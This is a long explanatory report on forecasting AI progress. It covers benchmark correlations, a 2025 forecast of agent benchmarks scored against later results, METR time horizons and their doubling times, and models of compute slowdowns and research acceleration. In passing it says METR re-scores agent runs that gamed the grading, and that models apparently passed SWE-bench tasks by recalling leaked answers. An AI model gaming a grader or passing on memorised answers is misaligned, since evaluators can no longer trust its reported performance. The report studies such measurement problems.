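Epoch AI warns that almost any benchmark will rank models released far apart in time in much the same order. The models with a METR time horizon range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could differ more from those of other benchmarks.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two groups of models take the same two tests. A model's result on each test, in logits, is its general ability plus a part specific to that test, and the specific part has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the tests is then the variance of general ability divided by the total variance. If the first group spans several years and its general ability has a standard deviation of 3, the correlation is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If the second group comes from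 a single month and its general ability has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the correlation is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. With normal distributions, the two tests rank a pair of models in the same order 86% of the time in the first group and 56% in the second.

Real forecasts show a similar drop. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress correctly ordered 83.8% of pairs of models on a benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. These figures imply that it correctly ordered only about 56% of the closer pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing, though this is a rough estimate because both figures are medians across benchmarks. The six leading models on SWE-bench Pro were within 4.9 points of each other, so every pair of them would count as close. BenchPress also identified only 72.4% of the models in the true top tenth of a typical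 benchmark.

Studies of agent benchmarks give mixed results, but a test close to the agent's work seems to be a better guide than a general one. *APTBench* reports mostly weak and negative correlations between general tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and Tau2, which simulates customer service. Scores on *AgentVQA* (2026), which tests the visual skills that agents need, had rank correlations of 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (a general test with images), 0.59 with GPQA Diamond (a set of hard science questions) and 0.44 with a chart-reading test. Scores on its spatial planning section had a correlation of 0.895 with scores on an interactive benchmark of physical tasks, although for a different group of models.

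Small samples make some of the favourable results hard to interpret. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which has agents study the inner workings of neural networks, reports a rank correlation of 0.8 between its scores and a general intelligence index across four models. A random ordering of four models would produce a correlation of 0.8 or higher one time in six.

### When the input tests are too easy

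A test on which every strong model scores near 100% can no longer separate them, and a formula that relies on it stops working. For example, Ruan and colleagues' published formula for AgentBoard forecasts a score of about 59% for any model with perfect scores on all seven input tests, so a later model with the same perfect scores gets the same forecast even if it is a much better agent.

Benchmarks become less informative about the strongest models well before scores reach 100%. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) examined five benchmarks question by question and found that each gave the least information about the models at the top of its range. Among models of similar ability, the raw score on one of the five had a correlation of only 0.21 with estimated capability. GSM8K scores correlated negatively with scores on a recent mathematics benchmark, though only 11 models had scores on both.

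Converting scores to log-odds removes the ceiling at 100% but magnifies chance differences between high scores. On HumanEval, a model that solves 161 of the 164 exercises instead of 159 gains 0.52 logits. In the middle of the scale, the same gain would take a model from 50% to 63%. A difference of two exercises could easily be due to chance or faulty tests.

Forecasters can switch to harder benchmarks, but then they have to refit the formula, and old models may score too low on the new tests to help with the fit. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress predicted scores for the newest third of their models less accurately when they trained it on the oldest third than on the middle third. The five benchmarks that best predicted the other scores in their table were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. None of these was among the eight that Ruan and colleagues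 had used two years earlier. Some forecasters instead use release dates or Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons, because neither has a maximum value.

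## A 2025 forecast of agent benchmarks checked against results

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used both release dates and Elo ratings to forecast the best scores that agents would reach on three benchmarks by January 2026. These forecasts can now be compared with results. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions; and RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. On RE-Bench, the agent's starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1.

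### Six routes to a forecast

Pimpale and colleagues started from either pretraining compute or release date. They adjusted the compute figures because developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient, to make them cheap to run. For each model, they used the least compute that would have given the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' curve.

Either input could predict the benchmark score directly. It could also predict an intermediate measure of general capability, which then predicted the score. The two intermediate measures were the first principal component of a model's benchmark scores and its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Two inputs and three routes make six methods. The two-step methods have the form

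capability = *c* · input + *d*

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *e* · capability + *f*

The second line has the form of Ruan and colleagues' formula, with one measure of capability instead of three. Substituting the first line into the second gives an S-curve in the input, the same shape as the direct method, so the extra step can only help through the data it lets the forecaster use. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first line only to frontier models, those that no earlier (or smaller) model had beaten, and the second to every model they had.

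They tested the methods on 38 openly available models and six ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on frontier models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
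|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute on both two-step routes, though compute was slightly ahead on the direct one. Each group had only a few frontier models, so the smaller gaps could be noise. But there is good reason to expect release date to do well, because the best models improve as developers use more compute and learn to get more out of it, and release date reflects both trends. Two of the 38 models illustrate the second trend, which compute alone does not measure. Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train and scored 24% on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 2 9B came out eleven months later, took about half as many operations and scored 39%.

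However, release date is useful only for predicting the scores of the best models of their time. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.2 1B both came out in September 2024 but scored 56% and 17% on MMLU-Pro. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, not just frontier ones, predictions from release date had an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for Elo and 6.8 for the principal component.

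The agent forecasts used the route from release date through Elo, which had come second in the backtest, because almost all leading models had an Elo rating. Most had no public compute figure, and many lacked some of the scores needed to calculate a principal component. The backtest only weakly supports using the method for these forecasts, because none of its benchmarks involved an agent and some test periods were as short as two months, whereas they looked eleven months ahead.

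### Low and high elicitation

Elicitation is the effort put into getting the best score from a given model, through prompts, tools, the harness and extra computation at run time. Pimpale and colleagues made one forecast for low elicitation and one for high.

The low forecast used results from 17 models run on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench in one simple harness with a shell, a Python interpreter and a file editor. Each run was limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. When the model's context filled up, the harness deleted the oldest messages other than the instructions. The high forecast added the best results from public leaderboards, where harnesses often retry failed tasks or include instructions written for one benchmark. For RE-Bench, the only scores available were METR's, for eight models. METR had not put much effort into elicitation, so there was no high forecast for that benchmark.

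Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their harness and 62.2% in the best public harness known to use the model, a difference of 1.2 logits between the two levels.

Elo was also a rough guide to agent skill, even within the simple harness. GPT-4o mini had a slightly higher rating than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1274 against 1268), but it resolved 7.8% of the tasks, while Claude resolved 26.9%. Elo ratings come from people comparing chat answers, which doesn't test the ability to fix a bug over dozens of steps. This matters less when forecasting the best model's performance than a particular model's, since some developer will probably have a model that is good at both chat and agent tasks.

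### The scores reached by January 2026

| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast | Score reached | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 76.8% | Too low by 23 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 80.9% | Too high by 6 points |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | 82%, in a different harness | Probably too low |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 82% | Too low by 16 points |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.13, on five of seven tasks | Probably too low |

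Claude Opus 4.5 scored the 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports the score from a run that the benchmark's maintainers published in February. The run was slightly late for a January forecast, but the model dates from November 2025 and no newer model in the run beat it. Pimpale and colleagues used a different harness, which had more tools but a limit of 50 messages that may have hurt models that tend to work for longer. Nobody seems to have run the late-2025 models in that harness, so some of the 23 points could come from the change of harness.

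The 80.9% is also from Claude Opus 4.5, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* takes it as the best score at the end of 2025. The forecast was 6 points too high, which is within the 9.5-point error expected from the backtest, so it was fairly good. Other forecasts were also too high. In a survey of 421 people, the median forecast for the same date was 88%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports a forecast of 85% for mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

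Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports an average of 82% for single attempts at 39 of the 40 Cybench tasks. The model had a code editor, a terminal and standard hacking tools. This setup is closer to a simple harness than to a system that tries many times and keeps the best answer, so the low forecast was probably also wrong by a wide margin. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had scored 60%, between the two forecasts, so the verdict on Cybench depends heavily on one release.

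RE-Bench is the hardest of the three to judge. The 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the test. The agent got 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and on four of the five tasks only the best attempt counted. Google left out two tasks because they require internet access. Taking the best of 16 attempts can raise a score considerably. An agent that matches the expert in one attempt out of ten has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16. The forecast was also based on METR scores, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 0.51, while Epoch AI gives the same model 0.61 at the end of 2024, so the two series already differed at the start.

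Even so, the formula's forecast of 0.73 was probably too low. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives pass rates from METR's runs, which use a different scale but cover many models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 35% and Claude Opus 4.5 62%. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly not the strongest agent, and Claude Opus 4.5 might have scored above 1.13 under Google's rules. The median survey forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, far closer than the formula's. On Cybench, the survey forecast was 62%, no better than the formula's.

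Three of the five forecasts, the two for SWE-bench Verified and the high one for Cybench, can be compared fairly directly with the results. Their root-mean-square error is about 16 points, well above the 9.5 points in the backtest.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach given thresholds, which made their uncertainty easier to see. Their high curve reached 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The actual crossing fell inside that interval, since the best score was still 80.9% in late February 2026 and Vals AI's archived SWE-bench leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5, run in mini-SWE-agent, at 97.0% by 1 September. The low curve reached 90% in January 2028, at least 16 months too late. For Cybench, the high curve's interval for 90% began in April 2026. According to AI World, Anthropic had already called the benchmark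 saturated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and that model was out by February.

### Run-time compute and the two curves

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they had not accounted for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Such models can get better results by using more compute at run time. Four of the five forecasts that missed were too low.

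The forecast's data included two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. In the simple harness, o1 resolved 34.2% of SWE-bench Verified, barely more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33.1%, and o1-mini did worse than GPT-4o. In February 2025, these results gave little reason to predict faster progress. The formula lacked a term for run-time compute, and there was not yet much data from which to estimate one.

Reasoning also made the two curves harder to distinguish. Pimpale and colleagues defined low elicitation partly by the absence of extra run-time compute, but Claude Opus 4.5 got its 76.8% in a very simple harness with reasoning set to high. In 2024, developers who wanted more compute per task usually had to build it into the harness, for example by having the model produce several patches and choose one. By late 2025, models could do much of this themselves, so a simple harness no longer implied little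 run-time compute.

The forecast was least accurate about the gap between the curves. The better harness had raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 1.2 logits, and the curves predicted scores of 54% and 87% for January 2026, a gap of 1.7 logits. The actual scores were 76.8% and 80.9%, a gap of only 0.25 logits. Assuming a constant gain of 1.2 logits from the harness would also have overestimated the gap, but by less.

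On Cybench, the predicted gap between low and high elicitation was wrong for a different reason. The high forecast was only 11 points above the low one, and Pimpale and colleagues suggested that this was because people had put far less work into harnesses for Cybench than for SWE-bench. "High elicitation" therefore meant very different amounts of work on the two benchmarks. A curve drawn through the best public scores can't separate improvements in models from developers' extra work on harnesses, so it projects both as a single trend.

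An alternative is to keep a single ability for each model and add the rest as measured quantities:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = ability from release date + effect of run-time compute + effect of harness − difficulty

Pimpale and colleagues leave adding a factor for run-time compute to future work. Each benchmark would need its own estimate of this factor, because the effect of run-time compute varies. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified when Anthropic let it think for up to 64,000 tokens and 80.9% without extended thinking. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, doubling the thinking budget from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens raised the score from 57.8% to 59.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. On RE-Bench, the number of attempts could matter far more than the thinking budget did on those two benchmarks. Some benchmarks limit run-time compute. The public leaderboard for CyberGym, a test of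 finding software vulnerabilities, allows $2 of model use per vulnerability, and Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely face such a limit. The equation also assumes that a harness helps every model equally, which may well be false.

### Leaked answers

If models solved some SWE-bench tasks by remembering leaked answers, their true scores were lower than the published ones. In that case, the low forecast was more accurate than it seems, and the high forecast was less accurate.

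The problem is hard to ignore because OpenAI tested for leaked answers in models that included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which came first and joint second in the February run. When given the number of a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that the fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from the fix word for word.

Memory probably can't explain the whole 23-point miss, which amounts to 114 tasks. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6 points. Memory may have helped on easier tasks as well, but models from 2024 could have seen some of the same answers. Claude Opus 5's later score of 97.0% is more suspect. The model failed about 15 tasks, but OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 82, so it must have passed most of the flawed ones, perhaps by recalling details that the task descriptions omit.

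Epoch AI had given a lower estimate of the share of faulty tasks, 5 to 10%, and noted that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model in Epoch's own runs. If that estimate is right, faulty tasks do not explain why the best score stopped at 80.9%, and the high forecast missed for some other reason, possibly chance. Either way, Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that a perfect agent would score 100%, and a curve with a lower ceiling would have flattened sooner.

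## Time horizons against release date and training compute

Percentage scores are of little use for forecasting once the best agents solve nearly every task, and both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench reached that point in 2026. A time horizon has no maximum because it expresses an agent's skill as the length of task it can handle, though someone still has to build longer tasks to measure longer horizons. METR, which introduced the measure in 2025, found that the logarithm of the best agent's horizon has risen in nearly a straight line since 2019.

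### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these people to new hires or freelancers, because they don't know the project beforehand. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

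Version 1.1 of the suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, which take from one second to at most 30 hours each. METR lacked usable timings for 29% of the tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. The 29% figure comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by two Berkeley statisticians.

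METR then runs the agents, with at least six attempts per task, and re-scores any run that gamed the grading. It picks a harness for each model on a small set of practice tasks, so a horizon describes an agent rather than a model alone (METR has also compared harnesses directly). To each agent's results it fits the curve

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = slope · (ln *h* − ln *t*)

where *t* is the task's length in human time and *p* is the agent's chance of success. This is Rasch's formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty, except that every agent gets its own slope. The time horizon is *h*, since *p* is 50% when *t* equals *h*. For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours and the slope is about 0.6. The curve then gives the agent a 98% chance on a one-minute task, 80% on a task of about 70 minutes and 40% on a task of 24 hours.

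Some tasks are much easier or harder for agents than their length suggests, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across the whole data set, where all of an agent's attempts at a task ended the same way 83% of the time. A formula based only on how long the task takes humans predicts about 60%.

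The last step is a straight line through the horizons:

log₂(horizon) = *a* + release date / doubling time

METR usually fits the trend line only to models that beat every earlier one, the same restriction that Pimpale and colleagues used. It doesn't use release dates to estimate each model's horizon, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

### Four doubling times

| METR's estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
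|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Version 1.1 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Version 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Version 1.1 of the task suite added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones, but over the full period it gave almost the same doubling time as the original paper. The choice of years to fit makes a much larger difference. Extending the version 1.1 line by two years gives a horizon 13 times the current one if the line is fitted to all the data, and 48 times if it is fitted only to data since 2023.

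METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026), uses longer tasks than before, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

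The same models did poorly when METR tested their judgment. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most of the tasks used to measure time horizons have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. In earlier work, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people assess the whole result instead of running tests on it.

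Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this objection with companies' data on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, he puts the METR-style horizon at 33 times the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times Google's. He estimated the METR-style horizons from a capability index, so part of the gap may be estimation error. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work were growing equally fast, they would be about 18 months behind. Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period for judging a growth rate, but if he is right, shifting the METR-style trend by a fixed delay won't predict horizons on ordinary work.

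### A forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that AI agents would reach by the end of the year on software tasks like METR's. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. The record was then about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she started from the long-run trend, which implied a little less than 20 hours, and raised this somewhat because progress might have sped up. Using the 131-day doubling time instead would have given a little over 40 hours.

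Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, already more than halfway to her median on a log scale. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, or roughly 16 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time. At the low end, the new model was hardly better than the old one, and at the high end it had already passed her 80th percentile, so the estimate alone could not show whether her forecast was on track.

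Cotra therefore relied more on the raw results. The suite had 19 tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and in March she raised her guess for the time horizon to more than 100 hours.

METR soon had too few hard tasks to follow the trend. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. It judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, based partly on additional information from Anthropic.

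If "about a work week" means 40 hours, the outcome so far is at Cotra's original 80th percentile. Her January median was too low by 0.7 doublings, or less than three months of progress at the current rate. Her March guess was too high by at least 1.3 doublings, so the revision made the forecast worse. The simple 131-day line did better than either. But the exact ranking is uncertain, because 40 hours is a round number from press reports, the new suite has a different mix of tasks, and another record could still come before the end of December.

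Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful at such lengths. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but most projects that take months divide into smaller jobs. If agents could divide and coordinate the work well enough, an agent with an 80-hour horizon might make steady progress on a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from knowing things about it that nobody wrote down.

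### Training compute and the effect of a slowdown

Release date stands in for whatever is making models better, and a large part of that is compute. If companies can't keep increasing their compute at the same rate, a line based on dates will be too optimistic. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out by how much, starting from

horizon = *F*(*A* · *C*)

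*C* is training compute, *A* measures how much further a unit of compute goes thanks to better algorithms, and *F* can be any smooth function. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

growth of horizon = ε · (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

Here ε is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more training compute. For algorithms, they borrow a standard equation from the economics of research:

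rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

*E* is the compute that a company spends on experiments. A positive β means that growth in *A* gets harder to sustain as *A* rises. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that its growth rate is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β, which stays constant only when the top and bottom grow equally fast. In the long run, *A* therefore grows at λ/β times the rate of *E*. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, the result is

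growth of horizon = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of total compute

Time horizons and OpenAI's total research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so within this model ε must also have been constant, which makes *F* a power law. If *F* remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The two historical trends can't establish a causal link on their own, since any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a fixed ratio, whether or not one drives the other. The causal claim therefore depends on assumptions, and the most contestable is that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress but researchers' labour does not. This rules out AI systems speeding up research by doing more of the thinking. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers, in which halving compute growth while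 staff numbers kept growing would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That answers the objection for human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI grew 1.6-fold a year, but not for AI labour that grows far faster.

They checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. They estimated horizons from benchmark scores for both families and also ran METR's tasks on Llama, though less carefully than METR normally does. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation within families and benchmarks. This rose to 94.9% after they adjusted for small models trained on inefficiently large amounts of text, much as Pimpale and colleagues had done. The adjusted slope gives an ε of about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8 if algorithms stay the same.

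This is a fairly weak test because larger models in a family nearly always score higher, so many rising curves would have fitted well. The horizons also levelled off somewhat at the largest sizes. The same slope implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, under which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. They project that a one-month horizon at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend, and that the delay at 80% reliability will be seven years. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow period. When they let ε decline with compute, as the levelling off might suggest, the delay for a one-week horizon increased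 from two years to seven.

Horizons have since grown faster than even the forecast that assumed no slowdown. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's in August 2025, they would have reached 40 hours in early 2028, but METR's November update suggests that agents have already reached that length. The projected slowdown has yet to begin, so this doesn't refute the claim that one will occur. But the method multiplies future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, and horizon growth rises by 60% when the doubling time falls from seven months to 131 days. Unless compute growth also rose by 60%, the old ratio is now too low.

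### Reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up. Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures, mostly with data from 2023 onward. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier models, measured its error on models released over the next six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test.

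Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts on three of the measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data show an acceleration but not its exact form. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more run-time compute within the same few months, so the data don't establish that reasoning caused the acceleration.

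The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests, as a possible reason, that reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

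Figures that predate this analysis suggest that growth in METR's time horizons sped up gradually. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jump in 2025 despite a big increase in reinforcement learning.

The change makes fits on pretraining compute less reliable, because pretraining compute is the same for every agent built on one base model, however its developer trained it afterwards. If nearly all the recent models are reasoning models and also have the most pretraining compute, the fit will attribute the gain from reasoning to pretraining, and its slope will be too steep. It will then overestimate the gain from the next increase in pretraining and miss gains from more reinforcement learning. Total training compute is a better input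 but still incomplete, since two runs with equal compute in He and colleagues' study had success rates 14 points apart.

AI progress also shows signs of a further acceleration in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's progress on AECI, the company's own capability index. The central estimate is that this progress has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR also made a broader estimate of how much faster capabilities are advancing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its range as about 1.3 to 3. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence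 that METR found most informative.

If METR is right about the cause, Whitfill and colleagues' main assumption no longer holds, and a slowdown in compute growth would delay long time horizons by less than they projected. Growth in the time horizons themselves sped up less, by a factor of only about 1.2, as the doubling time fell from 131 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days). However, those horizons cover models from every company, and the two fits may overlap in time.

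### Objections to the curve and the trend

Growth that will eventually level off follows an S-curve, which looks exponential early on. METR replies that a logistic trend fits poorly because growth shows no sign of slowing, and that tiny changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. That is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it doesn't show that none exists. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If the ceiling were 100 hours, the growth rate at a horizon of 12 hours would be 12% lower than at the start, and a doubling time of 131 days would have lengthened to about 149 days. Horizon estimates as uncertain as Claude Opus 4.6's are too imprecise to detect a change that small. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't show whether a ceiling exists either, because none of its eight curves had one.

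METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models, that could rise at different rates but never fall. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so difficulty barely increased over that range. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both gains are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

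Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by repeatedly holding out a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them. Both versions of the curve beat the straight-line formula on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new horizons for some of these agents fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

Their analysis also partly supports METR's chart. It assigns each agent a Rasch ability based on all the tasks, and once rescaled, these abilities almost coincide with METR's published horizons. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of general ability on the suite, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty might rise slowly or steeply with human time beyond 30 hours, where the new tasks are. If Cotra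 is right that long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, difficulty might level off again, and horizons could then rise sharply with little gain in ability.

Time horizon estimates for the most capable agents depend considerably on the analyst's choices. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had made the fitted curves too shallow and so inflated recent horizons. It then examined how other reasonable choices would change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

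| Change to the analysis | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Give all models the same slope | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only the private tasks and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min |

Counterintuitively, a better record on short tasks would shorten the horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there are no tasks beyond 30 hours to constrain it. The shared slope predicted held-out tasks better than METR's standard method, which is a good reason to prefer the estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes.

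The estimate drops on private tasks almost entirely because they exclude RE-Bench, whose tasks are public. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4.5 on several RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. If so, the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate. The adjustment for errors in task lengths is the least certain, because METR had to add artificial errors and extrapolate back to a case with no errors. All these estimates are below the published figure but within its original interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

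The doubling time is much less sensitive than the horizons themselves to how human times are estimated. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

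Multiplying all the horizons by 2.3 adds the same amount to each logarithm, so the line shifts up without getting steeper. With a 131-day doubling time, the predicted date of any given milestone would move about five months earlier or later, and this error would not grow with the length of the forecast.

Errors that affect only the newest models change the slope only slightly. Suppose measured time horizons double every 131 days over 25 months, but the last one is 35% too high. Correcting it would lengthen the doubling time to about 142 days if the line were drawn through just the first and last points. A line fitted to all the points would usually change less.

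An error that grows steadily with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them sooner. METR would then have underestimated how long the long tasks take, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. Only METR has the data to check this.

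## Estimating a new model's time horizon from a capability index

METR needs at least a week or two to measure a model's time horizon, and it skips some models. Companies usually publish benchmark scores on the day they release a model, so forecasters combine those scores into a capability index and try to estimate the time horizon from it.

### From benchmark scores to one scale

The usual choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it:

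ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = slope · (ability − difficulty)

Here *p* is a model's score on a whole benchmark, as a fraction. The formula is Rasch's with a slope added for each benchmark, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o, whose estimated ability is 1.77, would score 33%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 88%. With a slope of 1, they would score 44% and 66%, a much smaller gap.

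A fitting program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The program can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

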